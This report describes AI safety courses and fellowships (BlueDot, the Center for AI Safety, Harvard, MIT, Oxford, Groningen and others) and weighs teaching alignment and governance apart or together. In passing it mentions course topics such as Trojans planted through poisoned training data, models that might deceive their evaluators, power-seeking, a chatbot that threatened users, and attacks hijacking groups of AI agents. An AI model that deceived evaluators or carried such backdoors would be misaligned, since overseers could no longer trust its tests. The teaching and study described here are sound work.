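Four of the five courses that BlueDot named in its 2025 plan have appeared: *The Future of AI*, *AGI Strategy*, *Technical AI Safety* and the governance course, with "Frontier" added to its name. The fifth, *Defensive Engineering*, was not on BlueDot's course list in July 2026. BlueDot's *Biosecurity* course covers part of the same subject, is open to people from any background and teaches the biology they need. BlueDot taught biosecurity before the redesign, so the course is not really a replacement, and there is no equivalent for people who want to defend computer systems or power grids.

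BlueDot Impact offers fewer advanced courses than the plan implied. The clearest example of one is the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, a 30-hour project for which BlueDot gives priority to graduates of the technical course. The July list had no advanced course in governance. People who finish *Frontier AI Governance* can look for a fellowship, a job or further study, or apply to BlueDot for a grant.

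The largest change since July 2026 is to the governance course. By November, BlueDot had lengthened it from 25 hours to 40 and stopped recommending that students take *AGI Strategy* first. BlueDot has not explained the change, but it may have wanted to admit experienced officials and lawyers without sending them through another 25 hours of study. The longer course also leaves more time to fill gaps in their knowledge. The shared start is now tied more closely to the technical course than to the governance course.

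More changes may follow. In autumn 2026, BlueDot advertised for separate heads of *AGI Strategy* and *Frontier AI Governance*. According to an automatically written summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, the head of the governance course will set its strategy and selection standards, decide which audiences to prioritise, and take charge of the curriculum.

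## How did the Center for AI Safety move from a technical course to a combined one?

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety taught people who could already train a neural network or would spend a summer learning how. By 2025 it was recruiting political scientists for a course that assumed no knowledge of AI. BlueDot reached a wider audience by adding courses, while the Center wrote one long textbook and taught everyone from it.

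### Introduction to ML Safety

Hendrycks spent about eight months building the Center for AI Safety's first course, *Introduction to ML Safety* (ML stands for machine learning). In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the Center called AGI Safety Fundamentals the best conceptual overview of the field. But it saw no course on experimental safety research, and none with the lectures and assignments of a university course. It also thought most existing material expected readers to be unusually open to the idea that AI might threaten humanity's survival, and the machine learning researchers it wanted to recruit might not be open to that idea.

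This probably explains why the Center's course left its main discussion of existential risk until last, whereas the first half of the Cambridge course argued for worrying about AGI. The Center's course opened with a review of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and a section on how engineers in other industries analyse hazards. It then covered the four pillars. Under robustness, participants studied inputs that attackers design to fool a model. Monitoring included Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training data. The alignment lectures distinguished honesty from truthfulness. A model is honest if its answers match what it internally represents as true, and truthful if the answers are in fact true. Systemic safety covered forecasting, defence against cyberattacks and cooperation between AI systems, but no lecture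 in the course dealt with law or regulation.

Participants watched recorded lectures, completed written assignments and wrote code, for example to detect Trojans. For the summer 2023 round, the Center for AI Safety required a solid background in deep learning and told applicants to expect five to ten hours of work a week. It also said the course did "not overlap much" with AGI Safety Fundamentals, so people who had taken that one would still learn a lot.

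Ngo's syllabus for AGI Safety Fundamentals had no sessions on Trojans or cyberdefence, and the Center's course had no lectures on splitting up hard tasks or having AI systems debate each other. Both courses covered interpretability and the reasons a system might seek power. The Center also added a paper on goal misgeneralisation, another topic in the Cambridge course family, after a reader of the 2022 announcement suggested it. The courses differed more in the work they involved, since participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals mainly read and talked.

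In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an oil and gas engineer who had watched all the lectures praised the use of real safety engineering but found the boundaries between the pillars fuzzy. The engineer also could not see how better cyberdefence would help align an AI with human values. Thomas Woodside, who had helped create the course, replied that some kinds of systemic safety can stop attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models. That is a good reason to teach cyberdefence, but it has little to do with a model's goals, so the course already covered more than alignment even though all of its content was technical.

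### ML Safety Scholars

The Center first tried out the course in the summer of 2022, in a programme for undergraduates called ML Safety Scholars. Students had to be able to program but did not need to know any machine learning. They spent two weeks on machine learning, three on deep learning and three on safety, followed by an optional project. The project took longer than planned, so the programme lasted ten weeks instead of nine.

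The organisers took the first five weeks from online courses by MIT and the University of Michigan. When they ran *Introduction to ML Safety* on its own, they made knowledge of this material the entry requirement and recommended much the same two courses to anyone who did not meet it.

Students also discussed less technical readings every week. According to the curriculum in *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, the first assignment was to watch a popular documentary about AI and investigate one of its claims. The organisers added $4 to each student's stipend to pay for the film.

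The full stipend was $4,500, or $4,000 without the project. Woodside, who managed the programme, reported that over 450 people applied and just over 100 got in. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The application form asked whether people were free for 30 to 40 hours a week, and many assumed this was an exaggeration. Nearly half the graduates said they spent more than 30 hours a week on the programme.

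People who left could give more than one reason:

| Reason for dropping out | Students |
|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 |
| Wanted to spend the time on other things | 12 |
| Harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 |
| Plagiarism | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or got in touch | 4 |
| Work or school | 3 |
| Confusion about what staff expected | 2 |
| Unspecified | 6 |

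All 63 graduates completed an anonymous survey, because the Center required it before paying the rest of the stipend. Forty-four said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important.

### What a survey of graduates cannot show

Every graduate answered the survey, but it excluded the 41 people who dropped out, about two-fifths of those who started. The 44 graduates who came to think AI safety more important were 70% of all graduates. Among everyone who started, the share could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the dropouts had come to think so, to 82%, if all of them had.

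Woodside asked the dropouts for feedback and found it fairly similar to the graduates', though many wanted less work. This is some evidence that the dropouts were not much more hostile. None of the recorded reasons for leaving is a loss of interest in AI safety, but "wanted to spend the time on other things" could easily include it. The odds of dropping out were about five and a half times higher for women than for men, so the survey underrepresents women's views of the programme.

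Before they started, 90% of the graduates had already had some contact with AI safety or effective altruism, two-thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. They might have come to take the problem more seriously without the programme. To estimate how much difference the programme made, the Center would have needed to follow similar applicants whom it had turned away.

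Woodside thought the programme should have included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk, so even a real change of mind might partly reflect a one-sided reading list. Students also found deep learning so difficult that they spent about two weeks on the safety lectures instead of the planned three.

Woodside also tested whether earlier courses predicted graduates' grades. Having taken AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar group made no significant difference, which fits the Center's statement that the courses overlapped little. But having taken an online machine learning course made no significant difference either, so the grades may have been a poor measure of what people already knew.

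### The textbook, chapter by chapter

The Center was already working with other disciplines while it ran the technical course. In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety (2023) argued that reducing AI's risks required both research and regulation. That year it hosted a dozen philosophers for seven months and held a three-day workshop for 20 legal academics, policy researchers and policymakers. It also announced the textbook it would base its next course on.

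Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, set out to combine disciplines that no single text on AI risk had yet brought together. Readers do not need to have studied AI or philosophy, and they can follow the main points without the few mathematical formulas. The book has eight chapters, most of which grew out of something in the technical course:

| Chapter | Pages | Main content | Nearest material in the technical course |
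|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | 48 | Malicious use, AI races, accidents within organisations, rogue AI | Closing lectures on existential risk |
| 2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | 63 | How models learn, and how they improve with more data and computing power | A deep learning review for people who already knew the subject |
| 3. Single-Agent Safety | 61 | Monitoring, robustness, alignment, systemic safety | The four pillars |
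| 4. Safety Engineering | 62 | Components of risk, safe design, accident models, rare extreme events | Three lectures on hazard analysis |
| 5. Complex Systems | 41 | Why systems with many interacting parts are hard to predict and control | A few readings |
| 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | 79 | Law, fairness, economics, wellbeing, moral uncertainty | A lecture on machine ethics |
| 7. Collective Action Problems | 84 | Game theory, cooperation, conflict, evolutionary pressures | A lecture on cooperative AI |
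| 8. Governance | 49 | Companies, national regulation, international agreements, control of computing power | None |

The four pillars keep their names but occupy one chapter, about an eighth of the book. Machine ethics, which used to be part of alignment, now has its own chapter, the second longest, and cooperation between AI systems has moved from systemic safety to the chapter on collective action.

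The remaining material on systemic safety takes up about two pages and is no longer only about machine learning. Hendrycks still recommends using AI to find software flaws and detect epidemics, but adds that better ventilation and stockpiles of masks could be even more valuable. An engineer who wondered what cyberdefence had to do with alignment would more easily see why it belongs here, because the book is about harm to society, and a model with the wrong goals is only one possible cause.

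The technical course already covered a little safety engineering and complex systems. In 2024, the combined course added governance, most of the game theory, and the law and economics in the chapter on ethics.

In the book, Hendrycks deliberately leaves many present harms, such as privacy breaches and environmental damage, to other writers and concentrates on large and sometimes irreversible threats from advanced systems. Readers expecting a general course on AI ethics might be surprised by how much of it is about catastrophe.

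### Competitive pressure, from chapter 1 to chapter 8

Chapter 1 divides catastrophic risks into four kinds, and Hendrycks loosely matches each to a later chapter. Only rogue AI corresponds to the chapter on the pillars. Malicious use corresponds to governance, accidents within organisations to safety engineering, and AI races to collective action. AI races are the best example of how the book connects technical and institutional questions.

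Hendrycks begins with two examples of competition. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive announced that "a race starts today", and within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users. Earlier, Ford was competing with foreign carmakers when it designed and built the Pinto in only 25 months and put the petrol tank where it could explode in a rear collision. Hendrycks argues that a cautious AI developer will be slower than its rivals and may lose to them, so even companies that want to be careful will feel pressure to hurry. *AI Race*, a section of the online edition, includes a review question on how this pressure could undermine safety, and the model answer is that companies may cut corners on testing and training.

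Chapter 3 explains why cutting those corners would be dangerous. Nobody can yet evaluate AI systems reliably, partly because a system might learn to deceive its evaluators and researchers do not understand models' internals well enough to check. A company behind its rivals would be tempted to accept a good test result and release the model. Safety research can also speed up the race. Researchers developed learning from human feedback to make models safer, but it also made them more capable, which could bring new hazards sooner. Chapter 4 turns to the organisation, which needs a safety culture strong enough to resist putting profit first.

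In chapter 7, Hendrycks asks why companies would behave this way if the result is bad for all of them. He starts with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Some companies held back their chatbots over safety worries. The companies that released theirs first won attention and investment, and the others hurried to catch up.

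Repeating the game can make cooperation rational, because a player can punish betrayal in the next round. But if both players know which round is the last, they will betray each other in it, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. This is discouraging for AI because a developer that expects a decisive victory may not think there will be another round.

Hendrycks also uses an "attrition" model, in which two companies bid for a prize by choosing the probability of catastrophe they will tolerate. The company that tolerates more risk wins the prize, provided the catastrophe does not happen. Both bear the risks they take, whether they win or lose. If the companies are equally well informed, the model predicts that they will compete until their expected losses reach a third of the prize's value.

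If the prize is worth *X* and the catastrophe would mean a loss of *X*, a probability *p* of catastrophe has an expected loss of *pX*. This equals *X*/3 when *p* = 1/3, so the companies would accept a 33% chance of disaster. Hendrycks applies this to existential catastrophe by supposing that companies value winning almost as much as survival.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If a company thought the catastrophe was ten times as bad as the prize was good, and the one-third rule still held, it would accept a risk of only about 3%. Hendrycks calls this a toy model, and it is better at showing why companies might knowingly accept danger than at estimating how much they would accept. He also points out that real companies could take even larger risks by mistake, because they may misjudge the state of the race.

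The final chapter covers possible responses, including safety standards, liability for harm, targeted taxes and international agreements. These make more sense after the game theory. For example, a liability rule applies to every competitor at once, so a careful company need not fall behind by obeying it. Hendrycks emphasizes computing power because developers need it and because it is physical and measurable, which can help the parties to an agreement to slow down check that the others are keeping it. Without such checks, the agreement would do little.

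A technical course could teach the problem of unreliable tests, and a governance course could teach liability. Participants in the combined course also study the incentives that connect the two topics. But Hendrycks wrote the book so that readers could choose their chapters, and someone who read only chapter 3 would miss most of the argument. Weekly discussions covering the whole book make participants less likely to miss it.

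### Who the combined course was for

The Center for AI Safety first ran the combined course from July to October 2024. It asked participants for about five hours a week, the low end of what it had asked in the technical course, but replaced the coding assignments with readings, lecture videos and discussion.

The Center then looked for participants outside machine learning. In May 2025 Edson, a program associate at the Center, wrote to the European Political Science Association's mailing list to recruit researchers and professionals in political science and international relations for a course that would run from 23 June to 14 September. Edson argued that the economic and military uses of AI could upset the balance of power between countries, and that these experts could help to shape international norms. In October Edson sent the list almost the same message about a course starting on 3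 November.

The messages describe the participants the Center wanted, but they don't record who took the course. *Featured Projects*, which presents work the Center praised, gives limited evidence of participants' interests. The three projects it rated best from spring 2025 were about how far to trust the benchmarks used to compare language models, how insiders could help keep AI safe, and whether China would centralise its computing power. Both of the best projects from that summer were technical, and one was about attacks that hijack groups of AI agents. People with technical skills evidently still took the course and could use those skills in the project phase.

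### Did the combined course replace the technical one?

The combined course probably replaced the Center's technical course as a taught course. The Center ran the technical course, *Introduction to ML Safety*, in the autumn of 2022, and *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* (2023) lists dates from February to April for the next round. The last round with published dates ended in August 2023. The two 2023 rounds reached about 100 people in total. From July 2024, all the cohorts with published dates were for the combined course.

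The technical lectures and assignments had been public since 2022, so people could study them on their own. The new course was a poor substitute for anyone who wanted to practise detecting Trojans. It served a different audience, and the Center seems to have shifted its teaching effort to that audience.

The combined course may now be ending too, since its latest cohort with published dates finished on 1 February 2026. The Center for AI Safety still recruits from the same disciplines at a more advanced level through its *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026), which funds three months of research by scholars in fields such as economics, law and international relations.

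By November 2026, the home page of Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) was directing visitors to a free Coursera course, a shorter, updated version of the textbook. The course has three modules: the first covers what AI can do and what drives its progress, the second covers the major risks, and the third covers governance. The technical problems of making a model safe, which once made up nearly all of the Center's teaching, no longer have their own module.

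## How did university groups and other local organisers arrange the material?

Local organisers rarely write a course from scratch. They take a syllabus from BlueDot, the Center for AI Safety or another student group, then decide whether participants should study it together. Their decisions have depended a good deal on who attended and, at MIT, on what a nearby university already offered.

### How Harvard came to have two fellowships

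The Harvard AI Safety Team, now AISST, began in spring 2022 as a weekly meeting to read alignment papers. It had about 15 members from Harvard and MIT, and its founder wanted to encourage undergraduates to take up technical careers in AI safety.

That autumn the group and its new sister organisation, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), ran a much larger introductory course. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) reported over 230 applicants. About 130 people enrolled, in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending near the end of term. The organisers advertised on the mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and secondarily as a way of doing good.

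The organisers adapted Ngo's Cambridge syllabus. Participants did all the reading during the meetings, so the organisers expanded the course from seven 90-minute sessions to ten two-hour sessions. They watched how the groups that met early in the week responded to each reading, and replaced weak readings before the later groups met.

AISST started two weekly governance groups in the same term, so it was a purely technical group for only a few months. The governance groups began with 15 participants in total and kept 14. The technical course had lost more than half of its participants, but the comparison is of limited use. A reader from Stanford suspected that the 14 were mostly people who already cared about AI governance, and that a larger programme would keep a smaller share. The governance groups were also smaller than the technical ones, with seven or eight people each instead of ten.

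The organisers did not explain in that update why they had added governance. The best clue is the call for applications to a three-day workshop near Washington in February 2023, *Apply to HAIST/MAIA's AI Governance Workshop in DC (Feb 17-20)*. It was for people exploring careers in AI policy or in research on "governance, policy, and strategy". One of its two audiences was Harvard and MIT students who were interested in policy but had thought little about catastrophic risks, and who would first attend three two-hour reading sessions. The organisers especially wanted applicants with a technical background. This suggests that governance began as a second career option for the kind of student the group was already recruiting, and that the lawyers came later.

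AISST still looked technical from the outside in March 2023, when The Harvard Crimson counted 35 members and roughly 50 fellows and described research on detecting odd behaviour in AI systems and finding the components responsible for particular behaviours. By spring 2024, AISST's *Technical AI Safety Fellowship* recommended a separate Governance, Policy, & Strategy Fellowship to people who leaned towards governance. The group's *2024 Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowship and Socials in Boston* (2024) advertised the two fellowships side by side. The *Open House Handout* (2025) from the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard centre that studies the internet and society, introduced AISST as a community of "technical, law, and policy students".

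Ngo's syllabus had a week on governance, but by spring 2024 AISST's technical fellows did not discuss the subject. A separate policy fellowship made the week less necessary, as the second track had in Cambridge. The first fellows' preferences may also have contributed. Many of them named recent interpretability research as their favourite part of the course, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many participants had left. The organisers planned to introduce technical material sooner and had to make room for it.

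### What the two fellowships teach

In spring 2026, AISST's policy and technical fellowships had the same format, and neither had homework. AISST expects technical fellows to know the basics of neural networks, how training adjusts them, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Past policy fellows have come from Harvard's law, government and business schools, Harvard College and technical PhD programmes. AISST tries to group people with similar backgrounds, so law students may not meet many engineers even within the policy fellowship.

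AISST says its technical and policy fellowships each get over 100 applicants and accept about half. These matching figures are weak evidence that the two subjects are equally popular at Harvard. AISST was already using the technical figure in early 2024 and the policy figure in early 2025, so neither tells readers much about demand in 2026. Students may also apply to both fellowships, and AISST does not say how many do.

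AISST teaches some technical material to its policy fellows but no policy to its technical fellows. Its draft policy syllabus for summer 2025 spent the first week on machine learning, beginning with the first 12.5 minutes of a popular video on neural networks. The second week covered the risks of advanced AI, including a 20-minute reading on why alignment could be hard, and the third covered safety standards and regulation. AISST does not think people interested in governance should avoid the technical fellowship, since it expects the technical background to be very useful to anyone who later works on policy.

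AISST's policy fellowship became more political between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The 2025 sample questions included how regulators could audit advanced models and how new hardware could stop malicious people from building powerful AI. By 2026 those two were gone, and the new questions included how legal liability could encourage companies to be careful, whether American export controls on chips had worked, and how far the United States should put coordination with China ahead of winning. Another was how different "theories of victory" compare. These are broad plans for getting through the development of AI safely, from a pause to American dominance to international cooperation. An engineer could have contributed a lot to the 2025 questions, but the 2026 ones suit people who know some law or international relations.

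### MIT and Columbia

MAIA, by contrast, combines alignment and governance in a single fellowship. MAIA's *Get Involved* lists evidence of misalignment, technical approaches to safety, the policy landscape and careers among the fellowship's topics. About ten fellows meet weekly with two facilitators, or about six with one in the online summer version. Anyone may apply to the autumn 2026 round, though MIT students have priority. MAIA especially encourages people with machine learning experience to apply but requires no background.

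MAIA advertises Harvard's policy fellowship as if it were one of its own programmes, so it can run a mostly technical combined course and still have an option for students who want more policy. The MIT and Harvard groups have also shared weekend retreats since 2022. Few student groups have a neighbour like this, so MIT's arrangement would be hard to copy elsewhere.

Columbia's group, CAIAC, copied Harvard's arrangement instead. Its *Technical Fellowship* and *Policy Fellowship* each last eight weeks, have much the same entry requirements as their Harvard counterparts and share whole sentences with them. The sample questions for Columbia's spring 2026 policy fellowship are the ones Harvard used a year earlier. The main difference in admissions is that CAIAC accepts only people from Columbia during term, because of campus security. Its online summer round is also open to students from other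 New York universities and to professionals.

In the two Columbia fellowships, people with research experience in AI safety lead the technical cohorts, and people with academic or professional experience in policy lead the policy cohorts. A group that offers the two subjects separately has to find both kinds of facilitator, which was also the difficulty in Cambridge in 2021.

After an introductory course, students at Harvard and MIT can join their university's main group, which covers both alignment and governance. Harvard's group, AISST, generally expects prospective members to have completed either fellowship, and its members discuss both alignment research and policy proposals at weekly meetings. For students who stay, the separation at Harvard therefore lasts one term.

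### Oxford's three weeks and three weeks

In autumn 2024 the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) ran the *Strategy Fellowship*, a six-week reading group on when powerful AI might arrive, how far models would keep improving as they got larger, and what institutions and technical work could do about the risks. It taught newcomers together with people already working on technical safety or governance who wanted to see how their work depended on these questions.

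The following term, OAISI provisionally replaced it with the fellowship that divided halfway through. Cohorts of five to eight people met for two hours a week and did all their reading during the sessions. In the second half, participants studied the most promising ways to reduce the risks, from either a technical or a governance perspective.

Participants had to be accepted again for the second half, where they joined a cohort that matched their background and interests. By then they had seen the general case for worrying about AI but little of the detailed work in alignment or governance, so the first half probably helped them decide whether to continue more than which track to join. Unlike the autumn fellows, who had all considered both institutions and technical approaches, the new fellows studied only one kind of solution in any depth.

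The arrangement made staffing easier. OAISI paid facilitators by the hour and let them lead three weeks or all six, so a policy specialist could lead a governance cohort without first leading a general one.

It is unclear how well this worked. By about mid-2025, OAISI listed the fellowship among its previous activities and was running a weekly discussion for technical researchers, a reading group on AI control and an evening for working on projects, none of which was a general introduction. The organisers may have dropped the format because it disappointed them, or because they wanted to spend their time on people who already knew the basics.

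### Groningen's three arrangements

AISIG, the student group at the University of Groningen, changed its arrangement twice in about two years. It first taught only the technical version of AI Safety Fundamentals. The next year, apparently 2023–24, it offered separate technical and governance courses, announced in *Applications for our Technical and Governance AI Safety courses have opened*. Each lasted eight weeks, took about four hours a week and ended with a project. It helped to know some machine learning for the technical course and some basic facts about AI for the governance course, but AISIG would accept a willingness to learn quickly instead.

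For 2024–25, AISIG replaced both courses with the Center for AI Safety's combined course because the organisers liked that it covered a wider range of risks. In *Courses*, it invited former participants to return for the new version. It then again divided the students into technical and governance cohorts, because most had either a technical or a legal background.

These cohorts were much more alike than Harvard's fellowships. Both took the same course, with two to four hours of reading and two hours of discussion a week. Governance students still learned some of the technical material, and technical students learned some of the policy. Students could also choose the cohort that did not match their background. According to AISIG, the cohorts differed mainly in how deeply they covered certain topics.

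The technical cohort had extra sessions on subjects such as interpretability, attacks on models, and the behaviour of complex systems, while the governance cohort spent the time on case studies of regulatory, legal and social problems. The Center had taught interpretability and attacks on models in its old course for machine learning students, then cut them down to fit into one chapter of the textbook. AISIG adopted the broader course, but its extra technical sessions restored some of the depth the Center had removed.

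An organiser with a mixed audience can therefore use one syllabus and still teach engineers and lawyers separately, but the facilitators have to prepare extra sessions that the Center's course does not provide.

| Programme | Arrangement | Length | Reading outside meetings | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard technical, spring 2026 | Separate | 8 weeks, 2 hours a week | None | Basic machine learning; about half accepted in the past |
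| Harvard policy, spring 2026 | Separate | 8 weeks, 2 hours a week | None | No policy experience needed; about half accepted in the past |
| Columbia technical and policy | Separate | 8 weeks, 2 hours a week | None | Columbia only in term; basic machine learning for the technical fellowship |
| MIT, autumn 2026 | Combined | 8 weeks | None | No background needed; MIT students preferred |
| Oxford, early 2025 | Shared start | 6 weeks, 2 hours a week | None | Technical, policy or general interest; second selection after week 3 |
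| Groningen, 2024–25 | Combined course in two cohorts | One teaching block, 2 hours a week | 2–4 hours a week | Selective, looking for commitment and varied perspectives |

### Groups with fewer people

A new group may have too few governance students to fill a cohort. An organiser from the University of Southern California raised this problem in response to the Harvard update of 2022. All the members of the organiser's group were better at technical subjects than at philosophy, politics or economics, and the organiser wondered whether it was worth recruiting other people so that the group could run a governance track.

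AI Safety USC teaches alignment and governance in one fellowship curriculum, to groups of five to ten people whose backgrounds may range from neuroscience to law. It warns participants that those who know more about one subject may find the other less interesting, which organisers of combined courses rarely say so openly.

Georgia Tech's group added governance work without creating a course on it. Its introductory programme was a six-week technical fellowship distilled from BlueDot's course. Yixiong and Parv (2025), in *Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building*, reported over 160 applications and 16 cohorts of six to eight people in the 2024–25 academic year. The governance work began when the US government twice requested public comments on its AI plans. The group chose about 12 people to write responses, worked directly with public policy students and faculty for the first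 time, and turned the team into a governance working group. This arrangement did little for beginners who wanted to learn about governance.

The other groups commonly offer alignment and governance separately. AI Safety Amsterdam runs a technical course and a governance course, using BlueDot's curriculum and its own facilitators. NAISI's *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group* lists a separate organiser for each stream. Lucy and Josh's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a technical introductory programme and a policy reading group at the University of British Columbia. Pathfinder, which gives student organisers money and mentoring, likewise names the two separately, recruiting the leaders of "technical AI safety or AI policy" groups.

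Professors who teach the subject for credit can also combine the content but restrict the audience. *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), a course for Harvard graduate students, covered both the technical side of AI safety and its effects on society. Its prerequisites included proofs, probability and information theory, so most of AISST's law students could not have taken it. A seminar at the University of Freiburg, which shares its title with Hendrycks's textbook, presents the safe use of AI as going well beyond technical problems, but it meets on the engineering campus.

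### Who borrowed the syllabuses

At the end of 2023, BlueDot Impact estimated that over 100 local groups worldwide were using its curricula, though it had not actively encouraged them to. The estimate does not separate use of the alignment curriculum from use of the governance curriculum, or groups that followed a whole syllabus from groups that took a few readings.

The known cases range from close copies to loose imitations:

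- **Sciences Po, Paris.** Nie, in *AI Governance*, published slides and activities from a course taught in June 2024. They accompany BlueDot's 2023 governance syllabus and take much of their material from it. Other teachers may reuse them if they give credit.
- **Turkey.** AISTR's *First Introduction Session* describes a five-week governance programme that the group modelled on BlueDot's but tried to make narrower and more current. It received nearly twice as many applications as it had places, and some participants went on to BlueDot's own courses.
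- **Helsinki.** The organiser of VTT's *AI Governance Seminar 2025, Helsinki* kept the structure of BlueDot's reading seminar for a two-month course. The topics included the social, economic and environmental burdens of advanced AI.
- **Canada.** AIGS, an organisation concerned with Canadian AI policy, recommends BlueDot's governance course as preparation for its own self-paced course. In another description of the same course, *Canadian AI Policy Course*, BlueDot's course counts as the minimum background.

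Student groups also borrow from one another. BASIS, at Berkeley, adopted Harvard's policy syllabus for autumn 2025, down to the instruction to watch the first twelve and a half minutes of the neural network video. It added an opening week on the difference between AI safety and AI security.

Organisers borrow existing syllabuses mainly because choosing readings takes time and knowledge that a new group lacks. The Harvard and MIT organisers included experienced researchers, but they still thought a syllabus of their own would have been significantly worse than Ngo's. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a collection of lessons from student organisers, reports that most of them considered BlueDot's alignment and governance curricula a strong foundation for their own.

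Maintaining a syllabus also takes a lot of work. AIGS last updated its course in October 2025 and is looking for a volunteer to take it over because it no longer has the capacity to maintain it. The course relied on BlueDot for the basics, so AIGS had to maintain only the Canadian part.

Organisers could not so easily borrow a second course. Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS (2025), in *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course*, observed that many people finished an introduction to governance and did not know where to go next. Their follow-on course runs for eight weeks, with two to four hours of reading before each session, and covers subjects such as warfare, disinformation and how countries' policies compare. One session returns to the technical problem of controlling AI, so even specialists in governance study some alignment.

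This borrowing does not show what participants thought of the syllabuses. Organisers choose a syllabus before participants have read it, usually from a very short list of free ones. A participant in Istanbul or Atlanta sees only one course and cannot compare it with others. The Turkish group had more applicants than places, which shows that people there wanted to learn about AI governance, but they applied before they knew what the sessions would be like.

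The 100 groups did not all decide independently how to arrange the material. BASIS took its syllabus from Harvard, and Harvard's first course came from Cambridge, so a group could inherit Ngo's choices, good or bad, years later without ever having considered the alternatives. Groups could inherit the split between alignment and governance in the same way. BlueDot published the two subjects as separate curricula, and a group that wanted both ready-made would naturally end up with two courses. AI Safety Collab, which helps local groups run courses together, passed on a similar choice of tracks in *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer* (2025). *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) then offered a single curriculum.

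AISIG's decision to switch courses is more informative than most because the Groningen group had already taught BlueDot's material for two years. But its published reasons are about the range of the syllabus and the backgrounds of its students, and it gave them before anyone in Groningen had taken the new course.

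## What are the reasons for teaching the two subjects apart or together?

Organisers who teach alignment and governance separately usually give practical reasons: their participants know different things, their courses are short, and few people can lead discussions of both subjects. Organisers who combine them usually argue that AI safety involves institutions as well as machines. These reasons don't contradict each other, so the choice depends on how much a combined course would weaken the teaching of each subject.

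### Mixed groups

Jamie Bernardi, who ran the old Cambridge reading group and later co-founded BlueDot, concluded from the group's troubles that "a space for everyone is a space for no-one". Bernardi advised organisers to say what applicants should already know, such as how to code a neural network with a standard software library.

The argument for teaching alignment and governance separately is that people learn from a discussion if they can follow it and it tells them something new. Engineers and lawyers start with such different knowledge that one discussion will rarely do both for everyone. By this reasoning, they will learn more in separate groups.

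*Bridging Cybersecurity Practice and Law* (2025) reports on a university course that taught law and computer science students together. In focus groups, the computing students said the hands-on exercises were easy, while the law students struggled and asked for clearer instructions. The computing students wanted more technical content, and the law students found some of the readings repetitive. Yet the students liked learning with people from the other field and suggested more class discussions and other joint work. The study held only two focus groups of 20 minutes each, and both included law and computing students, which may have made them less willing to criticize the mixed class.

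*Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Life 2.0* (2024) is more favourable. The instructors taught students from many majors and thought that the lawyers' and computer scientists' perspectives had enriched every discussion. But they were judging their own course, which covered common applications of AI and did not require anyone to read alignment research.

Bernardi's lesson also applies less well to engineers and lawyers than to beginners and experts. In the Cambridge group, the regulars did nearly all the explaining because they knew more than the newcomers about the same subject. An engineer, however, can tell a lawyer why a safety test is unreliable, and the lawyer can tell the engineer what a regulator could do about it. This exchange fails when the reading is a technical paper that the lawyer cannot follow.

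A purely technical course can also leave the same student first bored and then lost. Lucy and Josh, who founded the group at the University of British Columbia, worried that this could happen when a technical paper followed a simple blog post. They sorted the participants in their technical course partly by how much they already knew, which may solve much of the problem without giving anyone a different syllabus.

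### Too little time

A simpler argument for teaching the subjects apart is that eight weeks is barely enough to introduce either one. Every session on governance leaves one fewer for alignment, so an organiser who wants any depth should teach only one of them. BlueDot said it left whole areas out of its alignment course because it had too few weeks.

University teachers have had a similar argument about ethics. In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) wants to add ethics to courses on the theory of computation. Dougherty admits that these courses are crowded but replies that machine learning and software engineering courses are too, and teachers have found room for ethics in those. The additions are usually short. For example, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can check every possible program for a given kind of behaviour. After proving it, a teacher could spend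 15 minutes on what it means for companies that promise to verify their AI systems.

An alignment course could borrow this method. A session on evaluations, for example, could end with 15 minutes on what a regulator should do about a bad result. Over eight sessions this would add up to two hours on governance, the length of a whole session, and each discussion would follow from something participants had just learned.

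Some evidence suggests that brief ethics teaching has an effect. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) cites a survey of Harvard computer science students in which 85% agreed that a guest lecture on ethics had increased their interest in the moral issues it discussed. However, it is much easier to become interested in governance than to learn how it works. Dougherty's own sources also suggest that teachers seldom find time for ethics. In one survey, only 12% of technical machine learning courses contained any, and Dougherty found no published example of a module built around a standard theorem such as Rice's.

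### Eight sessions under each arrangement

Suppose a student group can offer eight two-hour sessions, or 16 hours per participant. Everyone needs two sessions of groundwork on how AI systems work and why they might be dangerous, which leaves 12 hours. A combined course splits those hours equally between alignment and governance. In a course with a shared start, everyone spends the first four sessions together, two on groundwork and one on each subject, and then follows one track for the other four.

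| Arrangement | Groundwork | Alignment | Governance | What the participant loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, alignment track | 4 hours | 12 hours | 0 hours | All of governance |
| Separate, governance track | 4 hours | 0 hours | 12 hours | All of alignment beyond the groundwork |
| Combined | 4 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | Half the depth in each subject |
| Shared start, then alignment | 4 hours | 10 hours | 2 hours | One alignment session, most of governance |
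| Shared start, then governance | 4 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | One governance session, most of alignment |

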